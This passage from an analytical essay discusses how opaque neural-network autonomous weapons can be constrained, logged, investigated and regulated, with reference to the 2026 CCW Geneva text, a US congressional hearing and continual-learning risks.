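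An autonomous weapon moves the human decision earlier. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. They therefore have to judge an area and a period of time instead of a single target. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists limits on target types, duration and scope among earlier conclusions of the expert group that met in Geneva. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator.

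A short calculation shows how much such limits can achieve. Suppose a group of drones searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. In each square kilometre, ρ civilian vehicles come into view per hour, and the drones wrongly attack a share q of them. The expected number of wrong attacks is

N = ρ · A · T · q

If ρ is 0.5 and q is 1 per cent, a search of 10 by 10 kilometres for six hours brings 300 civilian vehicles into view and leads to three wrong attacks. A search of 2 by 2 kilometres for half an hour brings one vehicle into view and leads to 0.01 wrong attacks. The tighter limits on area and time reduce the expected harm by a factor of 300, even though nobody understands the network any better. But the figures depend on q, and the radar experiments with new scenes showed that an error rate measured in one place can be far from the rate in another.

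Ordinary code can enforce the limits on area and time, because it needs only a clock and the weapon's position, although jamming of satellite navigation can make that position wrong. A limit on target types is harder to enforce, because a network that outputs only steering commands produces no target label for the code to check. The developers would have to add a separate recogniser, which would sometimes misidentify targets.

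The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the type of target crucial, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. The bus may look the same in both roles, so a weapon that recognised vehicles perfectly could still attack it while it was in civilian use.

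Approval counts as judgement only if the person giving it has information that could lead them to refuse, and the time and authority to do so. Someone approving a single recommended strike needs to know what the target is thought to be, on what evidence, how recent that evidence is and who is nearby. Someone releasing a weapon into an area needs to know what kinds of object it attacks, how often it is wrong in similar conditions, which civilians are likely to be there and whether anyone can stop it. They can know all of this without an explanation of the weapon's individual decisions, so they can exercise real judgement about where to use a well-tested system even if it is opaque.

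If the person has none of this information, the approval adds nothing. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *General statement* (2024) calls this "nominal human control" and warns that automation bias makes it more likely as weapons become more autonomous.

### After use: records and replay

When an attack goes wrong, investigators depend on what the system stored at the time. They can't reconstruct a lost camera image from the final command, because many different images would produce the same command.

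| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor input, with times | What information the system received | The weapon destroys its own memory, or compression removes details |
| The network's internal memory, or all input since the start | Whether earlier events affected the output | Recording starts only shortly before the attack |
| Versions of the weights, preprocessing, checks and settings | Whether this was the approved system | Someone updates a component without a new version number |
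| Output, including anything a check blocked | What the network returned and what the check changed | The system stores only the final action |
| What the operator saw and did | Whether a person had grounds to intervene | The log shows "approved" but not the screen or the time available |
| Orders and limits in force | Whether the use was within the approval | A commander changes them by voice |

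Limited storage is seldom a good reason to keep no images. Uncompressed greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, at 30 a second, take up about 33 gigabytes an hour, which fits on a memory card. A radar or several colour cameras produce far more. Compression that discards small details saves space, but those details may have affected the output.

When a one-way attack drone explodes, it can destroy the card. If the ten drones near Chasiv Yar attacked without a connection or video, as their developer claims, investigators probably have nothing to replay.

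A replay puts the stored input x and the stored memory h back into the network with the same weights w:

a = π_w(x, h)

The investigators should get the original output a if they also reproduce any random choices the software made. Even then, the output may differ slightly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change how the results are rounded. If the system attacks at scores above 0.5, a change from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 reverses the decision.

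A successful replay shows that the approved network produces this output from this input, which makes a hardware fault or a tampered program much less likely, but it doesn't show why the network produces that output. Suppose a network selected a civilian lorry for attack and selects it again in the replay. When the investigators edit out the crane on the lorry, the network no longer selects it. The same happens when they restore the crane and edit out the muddy track behind the lorry. Both features mattered, but the investigators still can't tell whether the network had represented the lorry as a missile launcher or had responded to a combination of shapes that has no name.

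A pipeline's record might contain the label "missile launcher, 0.8" for the same lorry. The recogniser that produced the label may be opaque too, but the investigators would know what mistake it made and could look for other lorries with the same label.

The difference also affects who can be held responsible. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if nobody can explain the software. A criminal case against an individual generally depends on what that person intended or knew, so the record of the operator's screen may matter more than the replay. If the screen showed only a recommendation from a system with a good test record, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the operator knew the target was civilian. Investigators might then look into whoever approved the system for those conditions.

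Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide, and a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility. They argue that autonomous weapons cannot provide accountability because nobody can sensibly hold a machine responsible, although the law has only ever required people and states to bear responsibility. In practice, the gap arises when the operator, the commander and the approving official can each show that they acted reasonably given what they knew.

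### A network that keeps learning

The gap widens if the network changes after approval. Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data, from continual learning systems, which keep updating after deployment (*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Homeland Security Newswire). Each update changes the weights from w to w′.

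If the network is updated after a reviewer approves π_w, the force is using a different version, π_w′. A small update may change very little, or it may correct one mistake and introduce another, and the earlier tests can't show which has happened. To support a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent, testers would again have to run 299 trials without a failure, and they would have to do this every day if the network learned every night. Fifty drones that each learned separately every night for 30 days would produce 1,500 versions, and an investigator examining an attack would have to know which version carried it out.

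An enemy can also influence what the network learns. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare, all of which distort the data. If the enemy often displayed launchers that turned out to be decoys, a network that learned from these encounters might start to ignore real ones.

The danger from systems that learn on the battlefield lies mostly in the future. Areej cites the ten Ukrainian drones and the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, but acknowledges that neither case involved such a system. She calls for limits on where adaptive systems may operate, continuous monitoring and reliable ways to deactivate them. A stricter arrangement would be to freeze the weights in the field, collect recordings, retrain at a base and test the result as a new version. Directive 3000.09 lends some support to this approach, since it requires new tests when machine learning changes the way a system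 operates. Freezing the weights would slow adaptation, which can matter when the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage every few weeks.

A network with frozen weights can still adapt to some changes, as SkyDreamer did when a weak battery slowed its motors. Testers can examine this kind of adaptation before approval, because the weights that produce it stay the same.

### The September hearing in Washington

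The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The witnesses included no serving officer or weapons manufacturer, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' concerns than of current military practice.

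In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance spoke about the "approval button". Joseph Chapa, an ethicist from Boston, raised questions about the statistical inference behind a system's output, how the system fails, and whether anyone can audit it later.

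If a buyer asked these questions, the maker of an end-to-end system could answer the one about failure with test results and the one about audits with the records in the table above. The question about inference would be the hardest to answer, because the network doesn't output what it has inferred about the target.

### The text agreed in Geneva

Less than two weeks earlier, governments had agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. They negotiated it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, although the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished after midnight. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

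The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later. The automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records five main elements:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them
- a requirement of control and human judgement
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects
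- measures on responsibility and accountability

The description in paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day, the chair explained that the system's main function and the purpose of its design do not matter. If personnel have picked out a particular formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets". A system falls under the description if personnel specify only a class, such as tanks, and the system determines which objects to attack.

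By this reading, the text would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone if it did search for target types by itself. It probably would not cover a Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has selected. It would not cover Maven Smart System, because Maven recommends targets and doesn't attack them. An end-to-end network that turns drone video into a strike recommendation could therefore be completely opaque and still fall outside the text, as long as a person gives the order.

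The draft of July 2026 had been stricter about opacity. Its paragraph 39(c), which the ICRC's working paper cites, required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation of these weapons. Another United Nations transcript shows that Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability during the debate as a basis for human control and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text contains none of the four terms, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

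The remaining requirement, that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, is weaker than explainability, because a force can try to meet it by thoroughly testing an opaque network. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that an adequate understanding of the effects also depends on all four qualities. This is clearly true of predictability and reliability. Explainability matters most outside the tested conditions, where there are no test results and an explanation might be the only warning that the network is relying on a shortcut.

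The governments also disagreed over when a person must exercise judgement. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether this could include judgement exercised before the system selects a target. The final phrase is "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original word order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, and Russia said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

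Türkiye put on record the most specific reading of paragraph 36(d). It said the paragraph permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, and that control doesn't have to be constant or direct in every phase. If this reading extends to selecting targets, an officer could authorise attacks on a class of vehicles in the morning, and nobody would have to review each attack that afternoon. According to another United Nations transcript, Peru stressed that states cannot transfer accountability to machines, but that principle doesn't determine how often a person has to check what the machines are doing.

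In November the CCW's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to start treaty negotiations. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

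### Ban, restrict or judge by results

Few participants want to ban every weapon whose decisions nobody can explain. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. It comes closest to requiring explainability, because it links understanding a weapon to being able to explain its decisions.

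Explainability and predictability are different. A landmine is easy to explain, but it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. A network that evades missiles may be impossible to explain and still behave consistently in thousands of tests. A general ban on unexplainable systems would therefore prohibit some that are fairly safe and permit other systems that are very dangerous. The best argument for such a ban is that a system may meet conditions nobody has tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy, but warns that trained systems are not reliably predictable outside the conditions they were trained in, and that the proposed uses extend from air defence to cities.

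Restrictions deal with this problem more directly, because they keep a system close to the conditions in which testers have measured its performance. The ICRC's proposal to limit attacks to objects such as tanks and warships would also exclude many cases where a target's status depends on how people are using it. But a tank may stand next to a house, or its crew may be trying to surrender, which is a reason to limit the place and time of attacks as well. However, an enemy that knows these limits can move its tanks into a town, where an attacker that respects them couldn't use the weapon.

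Russia sees no convincing case for extra restrictions. It told the Geneva meeting that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm. In principle, anyone could test the claim about harm by comparing results. Suppose human crews strike the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks and a new system does so in 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, analysts would need about 2,300 attacks by each, under comparable conditions, and would have to investigate every one. The network would also have to stay unchanged throughout.

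By then the system would have struck about 23 wrong targets, so judging by results is much easier to defend where simulations and exercises can supply the results before the system is used, as in missile defence. For attacks on the ground, judging by results also requires a force to find out whom it has killed, and Overton accuses the British ministry of failing to record this.
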